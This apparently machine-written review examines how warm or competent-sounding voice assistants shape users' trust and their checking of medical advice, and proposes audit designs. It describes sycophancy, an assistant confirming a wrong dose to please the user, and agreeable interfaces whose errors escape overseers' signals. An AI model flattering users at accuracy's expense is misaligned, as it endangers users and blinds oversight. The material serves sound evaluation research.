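# Warmth, competence and the auditing of friendly AI voices

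## The question and the terms it needs

The warmth-competence model, also called the stereotype content model, holds that people's impressions of one another depend mostly on two judgements, whether someone means well (warmth) and whether that person can act on those intentions (competence). Psychologists developed it to explain stereotypes of social groups. Researchers have since applied it to robots and chatbots, which people also describe as friendly or cold, capable or inept. For anyone evaluating a voice assistant, the question is whether the model predicts when people will trust a friendly voice more than a competent one, and when that trust will keep the system's errors from being discovered.

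Suppose someone who uses the sedative Xanax for anxiety cannot sleep, and asks a smart speaker how much melatonin, a sleep supplement, to take as well. A kind, unhurried voice gives the wrong dose. One listener might ring a pharmacist before taking anything, while another might swallow the tablets and go to bed. The assistant makes the same mistake in both cases, but only the second listener is exposed to it.

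Something close to this happened in a laboratory in the winter of 2017–18. Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people written medical scenarios and had them question Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words (*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, 2018). One participant, given the melatonin scenario, asked Google Assistant whether the two drugs mix. The assistant read out a muddled passage from a website, which listed Xanax among the drugs that melatonin interacts with and then said the pair reduce anxiety. The participant decided to take both. A physician and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each decision could lead to, and they rated this one "severe". In the whole study, participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Forty-nine of those actions could have caused harm, including 27 that could have caused death.

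Those assistants were far weaker than today's. The participants also had little chance to check the answers, because the rules barred them from searching in a browser. Nobody varied how kind the voices sounded, so the study shows that people will act on bad spoken advice about medicines, but not whether a friendlier voice makes them more likely to. The question still matters with better models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who, the family alleges, came off her epilepsy medication on the chatbot's advice.

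### Warmth and competence

In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) gave the theory its standard form. They argued that people meeting someone new want to know what that person's goals are towards them and how effectively the person will pursue those goals. Perceived intent is warmth, and perceived capability is competence. To measure both, they had participants rate social groups on adjectives from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). In one survey, the warmth items were friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured and sincere. The competence items were competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent and skillful.

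Two of those adjectives need care when people rate a voice. "Trustworthy" counts towards warmth, so a researcher who uses this scale and finds that people trust warm voices has built part of that result into the questionnaire. "Confident" counts towards competence, so an assistant that names a wrong dose without hesitating can still score well on competence. That score measures perceived competence, but only accuracy affects whether the dose is safe. Fiske and colleagues also warn that the warmth people attribute to someone is distinct from the warmth they feel towards that person; a listener can, for example, find a voice kind and still dislike it.

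High and low values on each dimension give four combinations, and the theory pairs each with an emotion. To test the pairing, Fiske and colleagues asked 55 undergraduates how strongly each of 24 groups aroused each of 24 emotions, again on a five-point scale. The average scores were as follows.

| How society sees the group | Emotion predicted | Examples | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
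| Warm and competent | Admiration | Students, the middle class | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Competent, not warm | Envy | Rich people, professionals | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Warm, not competent | Pity | Elderly and disabled people | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Neither | Contempt | Homeless people, welfare recipients | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |

The predictions were mostly accurate. The one clear miss was that the groups in the bottom row drew more pity than contempt, though they drew far more contempt than the groups in any other row. The competent-but-cold groups drew slightly more admiration than envy, which the researchers had partly expected in the form of grudging respect.

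The students were reporting how American society views whole groups, not how one person hears one voice, so their answers may not all apply to a machine. The grid carries over better than the emotions, since few people will envy a smart speaker. A friendly but inept assistant and a capable but cold one have different faults, and a single score for how much people like an assistant hides that difference. Some evidence suggests that people do sort machines this way. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes experiments in which people preferred robots that seemed warm, such as ones programmed to offer encouragement during a card game, even when the robots made mistakes. That preference is much weaker evidence about whether people would trust a robot's advice on a dose of medicine.

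Psychologists have added several claims about how judgements of warmth and competence interact, including that people judge warmth first and give it more weight (primacy), that a good impression on one trait raises ratings of the other (the halo effect), and that comparing two targets pushes their ratings in opposite directions (compensation). The four-way grid is compatible with all these claims but does not imply any of them.

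### Trust, reliance and verification

In everyday speech, "she trusts it" can describe a feeling or an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people use automated systems badly, distinguishes the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which with a voice assistant means acting on its answer. Overreliance means acting on a wrong answer.

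Lee and See take the steps between the two from a general psychological account of attitudes. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. In the melatonin case, the listener might believe that the speaker usually gets medicines right, and so trust it, decide to do as it suggests, and take the tablets. Factors such as workload, shortage of time, perceived risk and the person's confidence in managing alone can intervene along the way. A listener may follow a speaker they distrust because it is two in the morning and the pharmacy is shut, or trust the speaker and still ring in the morning because the label on the bottle advises it.

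Verification means checking an answer against another source before accepting it. It needs its own measure because people can check an answer and still be wrong, since the second source may repeat the error, and they can reject an answer without checking it because it sounds odd.

A questionnaire on trust therefore doesn't measure reliance or verification, and these can differ greatly from what people report. Lee and See cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but used the automated ones less. They also cite a study built around a questionnaire on complacency, meaning a general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. In one simulated plant, however, an equation that tracked changes in trust over time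 accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the controls. Trust ratings are therefore informative, sometimes very, but a tester cannot use them in place of a count of what people accepted and what they checked.

The medical study shows how easily the ratings mislead. On a seven-point trust item, Siri's median was 6, Google Assistant's 4 and Alexa's 1. This ranking matches how often participants got something they could use, since they reached a decision in 100 of their tasks with Siri, 57 with Google Assistant and 11 with Alexa. It does not match the ranking by risk per decision. Siri produced the most potentially harmful decisions in total, 27 against Google Assistant's 20 and Alexa's 2, but the harmful share was 27% for Siri, 35% for Google Assistant and 18% for Alexa, the last figure resting on two cases. Participants told Bickmore and colleagues that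 they trusted Siri because it showed them links and printed their question on the screen.

Newer experiments record behaviour directly instead of asking people to remember it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with the help of a text chatbot that gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened. The researchers could then count how often people accepted a wrong answer, rejected a right one (underreliance), and checked at all. A kitchen speaker leaves no such record, so a tester of voice assistants has to log the listener's phone or watch what the listener does.

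A higher score on any of these measures is not always better. Lee and See propose a standard of appropriate reliance, which depends on calibration, meaning that trust should match what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds capability overtrust. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. When trust falls short of capability, people reject useful automation, as paper-mill operators did with automated controllers that could have helped them.

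Calibration also has to be specific to the subject. Suppose an assistant is right 98 times in 100 about the weather and 70 times in 100 about drug interactions. A listener who trusts it about 90% on everything trusts it a little too little on the weather and far too much on drug interactions. An average trust score for the product would look reasonable and hide both mistakes.

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a system into what it does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Performance is close to competence. Purpose is closest to warmth, because it plays the role that benevolence plays in trust between people. They argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that people may read motives into it once it has human traits such as speech. They advise designers to evaluate carefully any use of speech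 to create a conversational partner, because it can raise false expectations. This advice seems sound, since a kind voice is weak evidence about why a company built an assistant and no evidence about whether the assistant has the dose right.

### A warm voice and an assistant that agrees

"Agreeable" can describe how an assistant sounds or what it endorses. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or flatter the user, so it concerns the content of the answer. Vocal warmth is an impression listeners form from things like pitch, pace and tone.

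Suppose the safe dose is one tablet and the user asks, "Two is fine, isn't it?" An assistant might warmly reply that two is too many, which is not sycophantic. It would be sycophantic to confirm that two is fine because the user seemed to want two, even in a flat tone with no warmth. The two are easily confused because friendly wording can also change the answer. "I'm glad you asked" leaves the answer alone, but "you know your own body best, so go ahead" is itself the wrong answer. The melatonin error in the laboratory came from a bad web page and, as far as the transcript shows, involved neither fault.

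The distinction matters in testing. If a company releases a friendlier assistant and users start accepting more wrong answers, the new voice may have made them less careful, or the new model's answers may be closer to what they want to hear. A tester can separate these causes by varying the voice and the words one at a time. Yazan and colleagues did a version of this in text. They set which answers would be wrong independently of the chatbot's manner, so the warm chatbot gave no more wrong answers than the neutral one. In a real product, training a model to be warm could also make it less accurate, and listeners' ratings of its voice could not reveal this.

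### Two kinds of audit

An audit is any check meant to find a system's faults. The listener who rings the pharmacist is auditing one answer. That listener knows things no tester does, such as what else is in the medicine cabinet, but has only one answer to judge and usually no reliable answer key to check it against.

Testers and regulators audit the system. *‘Siri, should I take this pill?’*, from the New Zealand nursing magazine Kaitiaki, describes a small audit. Testers asked voice assistants questions about medicines and marked each answer out of six: one point for understanding the question and responding, one for a source without likely commercial bias, up to two for the evidence behind it, and up to two for accuracy against the New Zealand Formulary, a national reference on medicines. On the questions each understood, Siri averaged 5.7 and Alexa 4.5. The marking is careful, but an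 answer that flatly contradicted the formulary could in principle still score four out of six.

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a stricter rule. Clinicians would decide before testing which failures are critical, and no average score could make up for one of them. In a hypothetical follow-up service for Somali-speaking surgical patients, a single missed warning sign could stop deployment. Evaluators would also test whether patients understand what they hear and can act on it, so the audit would cover the listener as well as the system. Hussein presents this as an untested proposal.

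Most system audits leave out listeners, even though overseers depend on them for much of what they know. Listeners may complain or leave a poor rating when they catch an error, but they can't report one they miss. Lee and See describe a loop that can make this worse, in which operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even while occasional faults occur.

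As a working definition, an interface is too agreeable to be audited when accepted errors rise while the signals overseers watch (ratings, complaints and users' checks) do not worsen. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the user takes as right. Signals worsen when ratings fall, complaints increase or fewer users verify what they hear. Identifying a rise requires a comparison, for instance between a friendly version and a plainer one, with the same questions and similar users. Accepted errors may rise because the interface gives more wrong answers or because users accept a larger share of them. "Agreeable" covers both the warm voice and the sycophantic reply.

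Many friendly products fall outside the definition. A voice that people adore is merely pleasant if they accept no more errors from it than from a dull one. An update that doubles accepted errors and brings many complaints is dangerous, but it also falls outside the definition because the overseers can see that something is wrong. Whether a product meets the definition also depends on who monitors it. A regulator who reads only complaints may notice nothing when users stop checking, while a company that logs whether users open the cited source would see the drop within days.

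Usage data alone cannot show whether an interface meets the definition, because the logs look the same whether a user accepted a wrong dose or a right one. A tester needs to ask the interface questions with known answers, have real listeners hear its replies, and record what the listeners do next.

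## What the psychology of warmth and competence predicts

Before running a test like that, it helps to know how a friendlier voice is likely to affect listeners. Psychologists who work with the warmth-competence model have documented several effects, some of which suggest that a friendlier voice should gain trust and others that it should lose it.

These effects all concern impressions, and hardly any of the experiments behind them recorded whether people checked what they were told. To predict checking, we must also assume that people check a source less when it seems more able or more honest. This is plausible, because Lee and See describe operators who may watch machines less closely when they trust them. But Lee and See also cite people whose behaviour contradicted their stated attitudes, so a prediction about checking is always less certain than the prediction about trust it is based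 on.

### Primacy of warmth

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave undergraduates lists of adjectives and asked what sort of person each list described. One list was "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious". Replacing "warm" with "cold" in an otherwise identical list considerably changed the impression, making the intelligent person seem sly instead of wise.

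Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, review the decades of work that followed and argue that people judge warmth before competence and that warmth counts for more in how they feel and act. They report that people recognise words about warmth faster than words about competence, even when the words are equally long. When people see a face for a tenth of a second, their judgements of its trustworthiness agree most closely with judgements made without a time limit, followed by their judgements of its competence.

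The review cites research from Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory in which warmth and competence together accounted for 82% of the variation in how people perceived everyday social acts. It also cites a study in which researchers tested a dozen properties of each of 200 words for character traits as predictors of how good or bad the trait seemed overall. Only warmth and competence mattered. Together they explained 97% of the variation, with a weight of 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence.

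Those weights allow a rough calculation. Score a voice on each trait in standard deviations, a measure of distance from the average, and combine the scores:

overall impression = 0.58 × warmth + 0.42 × competence

A voice one standard deviation above average on warmth and one below on competence scores +0.16, and a voice with the opposite profile scores −0.16. The warmer voice scores lower once its shortfall in competence exceeds about 1.4 times its lead in warmth. These figures are only illustrative, because the study rated words rather than speakers. Even taken at face value, they imply that warmth matters moderately more than competence, which still matters considerably.

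The primacy of warmth implies that people will trust a friendlier voice assistant more and check its answers less. A listener who has decided within a second that the speaker means well has less reason to check its answer about a medicine with a pharmacist.

The usual explanation for the primacy of warmth fits advice badly. According to Fiske and colleagues, observers care more about warmth because kindness and malice affect other people, whereas skill mainly benefits the person who has it. But an adviser's skill benefits the person who asks. Someone who wants to know how many tablets are safe needs the right answer, so competence should weigh more than 0.42 in that judgement. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* (Linne, Schäfer and Bohner, 2022) cites earlier work consistent with this, in which participants chose warmth-related traits to judge whether others were trustworthy, but competence-related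 traits to judge their negotiating skills.

Another, simpler explanation for Asch's result is that the rest of his list mostly concerned competence, so "warm" or "cold" supplied nearly all the information about the person's intentions. A test that varies a voice's tone but keeps its answers fixed similarly increases tone's influence on the result.

People know that anyone can be nice when it suits them, so they treat a kind act as weak evidence of character and an unkind one as strong evidence. They judge competence the other way round, because a good performance is hard to fake, and they forgive the occasional lapse in someone they already think able, such as an absent-minded professor. If listeners treat machines similarly, scripted cheerfulness will do little to make an assistant seem warm, while one curt reply may make it seem much colder. An assistant with a reputation for competence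 could also make a noticeable mistake without losing that reputation, and its users would then have no more reason to check the next answer than before.

### Halo and compensation

Primacy concerns how much warmth counts. Separately, psychologists have found that hearing a voice as warm can make it seem either more or less competent.

Edward Thorndike first described the halo effect in 1920 as the tendency to let a general opinion of someone, favourable or not, influence judgements of their particular qualities. In 1968 Rosenberg and colleagues asked undergraduates to sort 64 traits into sets likely to occur in the same person. Their analysis produced one dimension running from socially good to socially bad and another from intellectually good to intellectually bad. *You want to appear competent?* (Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt, 2009) notes that people tended to expect someone who was good on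 one dimension to be good on the other.

If the halo effect carries over to voices, a friendly voice will also sound knowledgeable. Listeners should then trust the assistant more and check it less, as primacy also predicts, but for a different reason. Under primacy, listeners can trust an assistant even if they think it a bit dim, whereas the halo effect prevents the doubts about its competence that might have prompted a check.

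The compensation effect is the reverse. Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, manipulated how people saw a target on one trait and measured the effect on the other. Yzerbyt (2018), in *The Dimensional Compensation Model*, describes the procedure. Participants read 32 behaviours on cards, half by members of a "Blue" group and half by members of a "Green" group. To manipulate competence, the researchers gave one group six competent acts and two incompetent ones, and the other group the opposite. Each group also had two warm acts, two cold ones and four neutral ones, so the cards gave no reason to think either group warmer. Participants sorted the cards, wrote a short description of each group and then rated both. They rated the more competent group as colder. When the cards made one group warmer instead, they rated it as less competent.

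This is surprising because participants drew the opposite conclusion from material that favoured a halo effect. Before the experiment, other people had rated each behaviour separately, and they thought the competent ones were also somewhat warm.

The compensation effect is real but modest. In *Direct and indirect dimensional compensation*, Schmitz and Yzerbyt used 24 behaviours and analysed answers from 414 Americans. On a seven-point scale, the group with the better behaviours on one trait scored 1.92 points higher than the other group on that trait (5.71 against 3.79) and 0.36 points lower on the other trait (4.69 against 5.05). A reaction-time test, which leaves less room for polite answers, showed the same pattern, and the effect was weak there too.

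A friendly voice corresponds to experiments that manipulate warmth. *The many faces of compensation* (Schmitz, Vanbeneden and Yzerbyt, 2024) reports one in which 66 students, most of them women, read about two groups that differed in warmth but had equal evidence of competence. The students rated the warmer group higher on warmth (4.57 against 2.32) but lower on competence (3.56 against 4.23), a drop of about 0.3 points of competence for each extra point of warmth.

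Under the trait-word weights, the warmer group gains 0.58 × 2.25, or about 1.31, for warmth and loses 0.42 × 0.67, or about 0.28, for competence, so it still comes out roughly one point ahead. The loss would outweigh the gain only if competence had more than 77% of the weight. On these figures, compensation will seldom make people prefer the colder of two voices overall. But it should make them doubt more whether the friendlier voice knows what it is talking about, and so trust its facts less and check them more against a second source.

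In *A question of compensation*, Kervyn, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2009) showed people two groups that differed in either warmth or competence and let them choose questions to ask each. Participants preferred to ask the high-scoring group negative questions about the other trait, so a warm group would face questions that presumed incompetence. A suspicious listener might likewise probe a friendly assistant for mistakes. But the questioning was lopsided, and when new readers saw answers to the chosen questions, Yzerbyt reports, they also came to see each group as strong on one trait and weak on the other. So people who probe a friendly assistant more may still do so unfairly.

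#### When each effect appears

Compensation depends mostly on comparison. In another of the 2005 experiments, each participant read about only the competent group or only the incompetent one. Compensation disappeared, and participants saw the competent group as slightly warmer, which is the halo pattern.

The comparison need not be explicit. In a study that Yzerbyt recounts, people who had just rated Brazil then rated Canada as more competent than warm, while people who had just rated Japan rated Canada as warmer than competent. People who rated Canada without rating another country first rated it as moderate on both. A listener who switches from a brusque satnav to a chatty smart speaker might compare the two in the same way.

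Compensation also needs a clear difference between the two targets, and favouritism replaces it when people belong to one of two groups in conflict. It seems specific to warmth and competence. *Compensation between warmth and competence* (Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd, 2010) concludes that comparing targets on other pairs of traits doesn't produce it, and when researchers added healthiness as a third trait, they found a halo effect.

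The same pair of assistants could therefore produce opposite results in different settings. Someone who has one speaker in the kitchen and no rival in mind should show a halo. Someone who tries six voices in a settings menu, or hears two versions in a laboratory, should show compensation. A company that tests its voices side by side may conclude that friendliness makes users sceptical, and then sell the friendly voice to people who will hear it alone. Selling two contrasting personas could also make them seem more different than they are. Kervyn and colleagues had 79 undergraduates read about either a warm, incompetent group and a cold, competent one, or two groups of which one was better on both traits. The evidence for each difference was equally strong, but participants perceived larger gaps between the first pair, averaging 4.19 points out of a possible 8, against 3.29 for the second.

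It is unclear how far this applies to machines. Schmitz and Yzerbyt discuss four possible motives for compensating: keeping the peace between groups, believing that society is fair, protecting one's own group's worth and avoiding the appearance of prejudice. They favour the fairness motive as the explanation for why outside observers compensate. Few people feel they owe a smart speaker fairness, so the effect may be weaker for AI voices than for people.

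The 66 students in the experiment also chose 350 times between two blurred faces to build up a picture of what members of each group looked like, and the researchers averaged their choices into one face per group. New judges who saw the two faces side by side rated the warmer group's face much warmer (5.02 against 3.01) and far less dominant, but no less competent (4.27 against 4.15, a difference small enough to be chance). This is another reason for caution, because tone of voice is also a non-verbal cue, so a friendly voice could lose authority without seeming any less able, even in direct comparison.

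Researchers can also mistake one effect for the other. *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* (Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt, 2019) notes that the literature contains both patterns and looks for a statistical way to separate them. An invented example shows why this is necessary. Suppose one listener gives a friendly voice 6 for warmth and 5 for competence, and a plain voice 4 and 6. A stricter listener gives the friendly voice 3 and 2, and the plain voice 1 and 3. Both listeners rate the friendly voice as warmer but less competent. If the four pairs of scores are pooled, however, warmth and competence correlate positively, at 0.61, because one listener gives higher scores on both traits.

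The same problem makes some published correlations hard to interpret. *Too old to telework?*, a study of bias in hiring, found that ratings of applicants' warmth and competence rose and fell together, and suggested a halo effect as the reason. That may be right, but a strong positive correlation can't confirm it unless the analysis separates differences between raters from differences between the people they rate.

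### Friendliness and honesty

In 2007 Leach, Ellemers and Barreto argued that warmth combines two traits, sociability (being friendly and likeable) and morality (being honest, sincere and trustworthy). They found that morality mattered more than either sociability or competence when people evaluated their own groups. In 2014 Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin reported that moral character also generally did more than social warmth to shape people's overall impressions of individuals. A person can have one trait without the other, as with a sociable con artist or a blunt but honest doctor.

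An assistant's tone mostly conveys sociability. A gentle pitch and an unhurried pace make a voice pleasant, but they don't reveal whether the assistant will admit that it doesn't know the right dose, or mention that its source sells the tablets. Listeners could learn that only from what the assistant says over many exchanges.

Trust in advice depends more on honesty than on friendliness. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, a study of how people judge speakers, summarises the view in persuasion research that credibility combines expertise with trustworthiness, so a credible speaker knows the subject and has no ulterior motive. People are also easier to influence when they like the speaker, but researchers treat liking as a separate factor. A friendly voice may therefore persuade people because they like it, without convincing them that it is honest or well informed.

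Much of the evidence for the primacy of warmth is evidence for the primacy of morality. Wojciszke called the first dimension "morality", and the traits he counted under it included fair, generous, honest and righteous. The experiment with brief glimpses of faces measured how trustworthy the faces seemed. A friendly tone therefore benefits from this primacy only if listeners take it as a sign of honesty.

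Fiske and colleagues concede that combining warmth and trust is open to quibbles, but point out that the two consistently appear together. The averaged faces support this, since a separate set of judges rated the warmer group's face 4.71 for trustworthiness and the colder group's 2.95. People who know nothing else about a stranger seem to read goodwill and honesty from the same cues. The distinction between goodwill and honesty should matter more once people have other evidence, for instance after a cheerful assistant has given them two different answers to the same question. Its cheerful tone should then do little for trust, because it doesn't restore the impression of honesty.

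### Competence, warmth and the motive to be accurate

Linne and colleagues directly tested what happens when a source is warm but not very able, or able but cold, which the evidence above does not settle. In their first study, 92 people, mostly students, read a shower foam review attributed to 153 lawyers, career women, housewives, disabled people or students. The text was otherwise the same for everyone. Participants' ratings matched the stereotypes the groups stood for. They rated lawyers and career women as more competent (5.61 against 4.23 on a seven-point scale) and housewives and disabled people as warmer (5.03 against 3.67).

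Participants said they were more likely to buy or recommend the foam when competent, cold groups endorsed it (an average of 3.49 out of 7) than when warm, less competent groups did (2.45), the opposite of what we would expect if warmth had primacy in persuasion. The average for students, whom participants saw as both warm and fairly competent, was 3.40, so adding warmth to competence gained nothing. People in a pilot study had picked housewives as the group that knew most about the product, yet housewives' endorsement counted for less than that of groups who seemed generally competent. A voice assistant that sounds clever might therefore be more persuasive than one that knows the subject.

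Linne and colleagues suspected that taking part in a study had put people in a mood to get things right, so in the second study they varied the mood. They asked 203 people to imagine a game that involved moving through ropes strung between trees. Some imagined taking care not to touch any ropes, which was meant to make them think about accuracy. Others imagined holding hands with fellow players and not minding the ropes, which was meant to make them think about connection. Everyone then read the foam review. People thinking about accuracy leaned towards the competent groups, while those thinking about connection leaned towards the warm ones.

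The evidence for this reversal is thin. The key test was barely significant (p = 0.046, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and a broader comparison of all six conditions found no significant difference. Average ratings of particular features of the foam, such as its price, favoured the warm groups in the second study but the competent groups in the first. The first study was also small, with only a 66% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Liking a shower foam is a matter of taste, so participants could not be wrong about it as they could about a dose.

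The results on scrutiny are more useful for predicting whether people will check what they are told. The review mixed strong and weak arguments to test how well people told them apart. In the first study, features supported by strong arguments averaged 6.27 and those supported by weak ones 3.96, and the gap did not reliably depend on who was speaking. Motive made some difference in the second study, where the gap was 2.61 points for people thinking about accuracy and 1.91 for people thinking about connection. On this evidence, a sociable frame of mind makes people less critical, but a friendly source does not.

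A friendly voice may therefore change how far people agree with an answer without changing how carefully they examine it, which differs from what both primacy and halo predict. But an assistant that invites users to chat could reduce their scrutiny by changing what they want from the conversation. One caveat is that participants could read and weigh the arguments about the foam, whereas an assistant that states a dose aloud often gives no argument for it. People rely more on their impression of a source when they can't or won't assess the message itself.

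### Are there really two dimensions?

In 2015, Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt defended the model against the criticism about morality. They described warmth as an umbrella covering both sociability and morality, and argued that the original definition had always included moral traits. That is a fair reading of the 2002 survey, which included "sincere" and "trustworthy". But researchers later dropped the moral items from some of their scales. The best-known plot in the 2007 review, for example, uses only "warm" and "friendly" to measure warmth. A study that uses only those two words measures sociability, even if the result is labelled warmth.

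Some psychologists similarly divide competence into ability (skilled, efficient) and assertiveness (ambitious, self-confident), and the face experiment shows that cues can convey dominance without conveying skill. A tester who averages ability and assertiveness will credit a brisk, confident voice with knowledge because of its manner.

Koch and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in 2016, when they proposed that people sort social groups mainly by socioeconomic success and by whether the groups' beliefs are progressive or conservative. Supporters of the two models have since written joint papers that set out when each is adequate. Ratings of warmth and competence would not capture a listener's sense that an assistant leans left or right, though that impression could easily affect whether the listener trusts it on a contested subject.

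The two-dimensional account has considerable support. By 2007 researchers had found its main pattern in 19 nations on four continents. In every one, people saw the rich as capable but not nice, and older people as nice but not capable. This finding is compatible with rival accounts. The model is a reasonable first sketch of what listeners notice in a voice, provided evaluators measure honesty separately from friendliness and ability separately from confidence.

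The evidence for compensation is narrower. Yzerbyt helped discover the effect and is an author of both recent confirmations, the one with 414 Americans and the one with faces, so neither is independent. Primacy has a more immediate problem with machines, since *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that warmth alone made a text assistant less persuasive.

### The predictions side by side

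Each prediction in the table compares a friendlier voice with a plainer one that gives the same answers, because warmth training may also change a model's accuracy.

Primacy and halo both predict more trust and less checking, so that pattern alone would not show which one caused it. Competence ratings can separate them, because only halo requires the friendly voice to seem more competent. A tester could distinguish halo from compensation by having some listeners hear one voice and others hear both. The two rows on motive come from a single pair of studies and are the most tentative.

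| Effect | Condition | Predicted trust | Predicted checking | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy of warmth | The two voices seem equally competent | Higher for the friendly voice | Lower | Trust is no higher for the friendly voice, or an equal gain in perceived competence raises trust more |
| Halo | Each listener hears one voice and has no rival in mind | Higher, because the friendly voice also seems more able | Lower | Separate groups of listeners rate the friendly voice no more competent than the plain one |
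| Compensation | Listeners compare two voices that clearly differ in warmth | Lower on matters of fact | Higher | Listeners who hear both rate the friendlier voice as equally or more competent |
| Morality over sociability | The friendly voice seems more pleasant but no more honest or able | About the same | About the same | Trust rises although perceived honesty and competence do not |
| Motive to be accurate | The friendly voice seems less able, and listeners want the right answer | Lower for the friendly voice | Higher for both voices than among listeners who want connection | Listeners who want accuracy agree more with the friendly voice, or check no more than others |
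| Motive to connect | The friendly voice seems less able, and listeners want company or rapport | Higher for the friendly voice | Lower for both voices than among listeners who want accuracy | Listeners who want rapport agree no more with the friendly voice, or check only that voice less |

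## How to make a voice sound warm or competent, and check that it does

Testing these predictions requires at least two voices that listeners hear as different in warmth. To test for primacy, the voices must also seem equally competent, which is hard because most changes that make a voice sound warmer also make it sound more competent.

### What listeners hear in a single "hello"

For *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*, McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014) recorded 64 Scottish speakers, half of them men, reading a telephone conversation in a neutral tone. They extracted each speaker's "hello", which lasted about 0.39 seconds, and had 320 other people rate the voices from 1 to 9. Each listener rated only one of ten traits, to prevent a halo effect.

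The listeners largely agreed in their ratings. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently raters score the same items, was 0.92 for warmth and 0.90 for competence, out of a maximum of 1. Some voices reliably sounded warmer than others even though every speaker had tried to be neutral, so a tester can't get a neutral voice just by asking for one.

Two underlying dimensions accounted for 88% of the variation in eight of the traits. One was likeability, which ran from unpleasant to likeable and trustworthy, and the other was dominance. Warmth correlated 0.91 with likeability for both sexes. Competence had no dimension of its own. It was associated with likeability in both sexes, and with dominance mainly in men. Its correlations with likeability and dominance were 0.70 and 0.63 for men's voices, and 0.88 and 0.20 for women's.

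These figures allow an estimate of how closely warmth and competence went together. Multiply the two traits' correlations with each dimension and add the results:

- men: 0.91 × 0.70 + (−0.35) × 0.63 ≈ 0.42
- women: 0.91 × 0.88 + (−0.12) × 0.20 ≈ 0.78

Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the overlap is not just a halo effect, where a listener's judgment of one trait influences their judgment of the other. The overlap suggests that a tester can more easily vary warmth separately from competence in a male voice than in a female one.

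*Judgements of a speaker’s personality are correlated across differing content* (Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer, 2018) found that impressions from a single word correlate with impressions from a whole sentence.

### The acoustic cues

The most detailed figures on separate cues come from a University of Essex doctoral thesis, *Communication of trustworthiness in human and synthesised speech* (Maltezou, 2025). Maltezou collected 1,152 recordings from 96 men and women who were White, Black or South Asian, and either under or over 60. Each person spoke both in a natural tone and while trying to sound trustworthy. In one experiment, 288 listeners each rated 72 recordings for trustworthiness, warmth and competence on seven-point scales.

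Maltezou then estimated how much the ratings changed when one cue rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. The figures for pitch variation by ethnic group combine two of the thesis's estimates.

| Cue, raised by one standard deviation | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Pitch variation, White speakers | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Pitch variation, Black speakers | +0.10 | 0.00 |
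| Pitch variation, South Asian speakers | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Duration (slower speech) | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Average sound energy | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Clarity of tone (harmonics-to-noise ratio) | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Flutter in loudness (shimmer) | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Flutter in pitch (jitter) | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Every sizeable effect pushes both traits in the same direction. No cue here makes a voice much warmer and less competent, or the reverse.

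**Pitch.** Higher voices sounded warmer and, to a lesser extent, more competent. But the model pooled men and women without including the speaker's sex, so this effect may arise partly because listeners rated women as warmer. McAleer and colleagues analysed the sexes separately and found that men with higher voices sounded more likeable and less dominant. Among women, average pitch did not predict likeability, and higher voices sounded slightly more dominant. Raising the pitch of a female-voiced assistant may therefore not make it sound warmer.

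Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025) concluded that pitch alone also gives inconclusive results in the wider literature. Their review, *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, covered 24 studies, 21 of which examined pitch or something related to it.

**Pitch range.** A livelier melody slightly helped White speakers and slightly hurt South Asian ones, so a designer can't assume that more intonation will make every accent sound warmer. In McAleer and colleagues' recordings, a wider range made women sound more likeable. The direction the pitch should move is less clear. In their discussion, they credit a rising "hello", but the statistic they report for the change in pitch from start to end is negative, which implies a falling one.

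**Speed and pauses.** Faster speech made voices sound warmer and more competent, with a slightly larger effect on competence. The reviewers also cite research in which faster speakers seemed more competent, credible and willing to help. But the same team notes elsewhere that people seem to favour slower, lower voices in healthcare because they sound calm and empathetic, so speeding up could be a mistake for an assistant telling someone what dose of medicine to take. The Essex study measured the length of the whole recording, so it can't separate slow speech from pauses.

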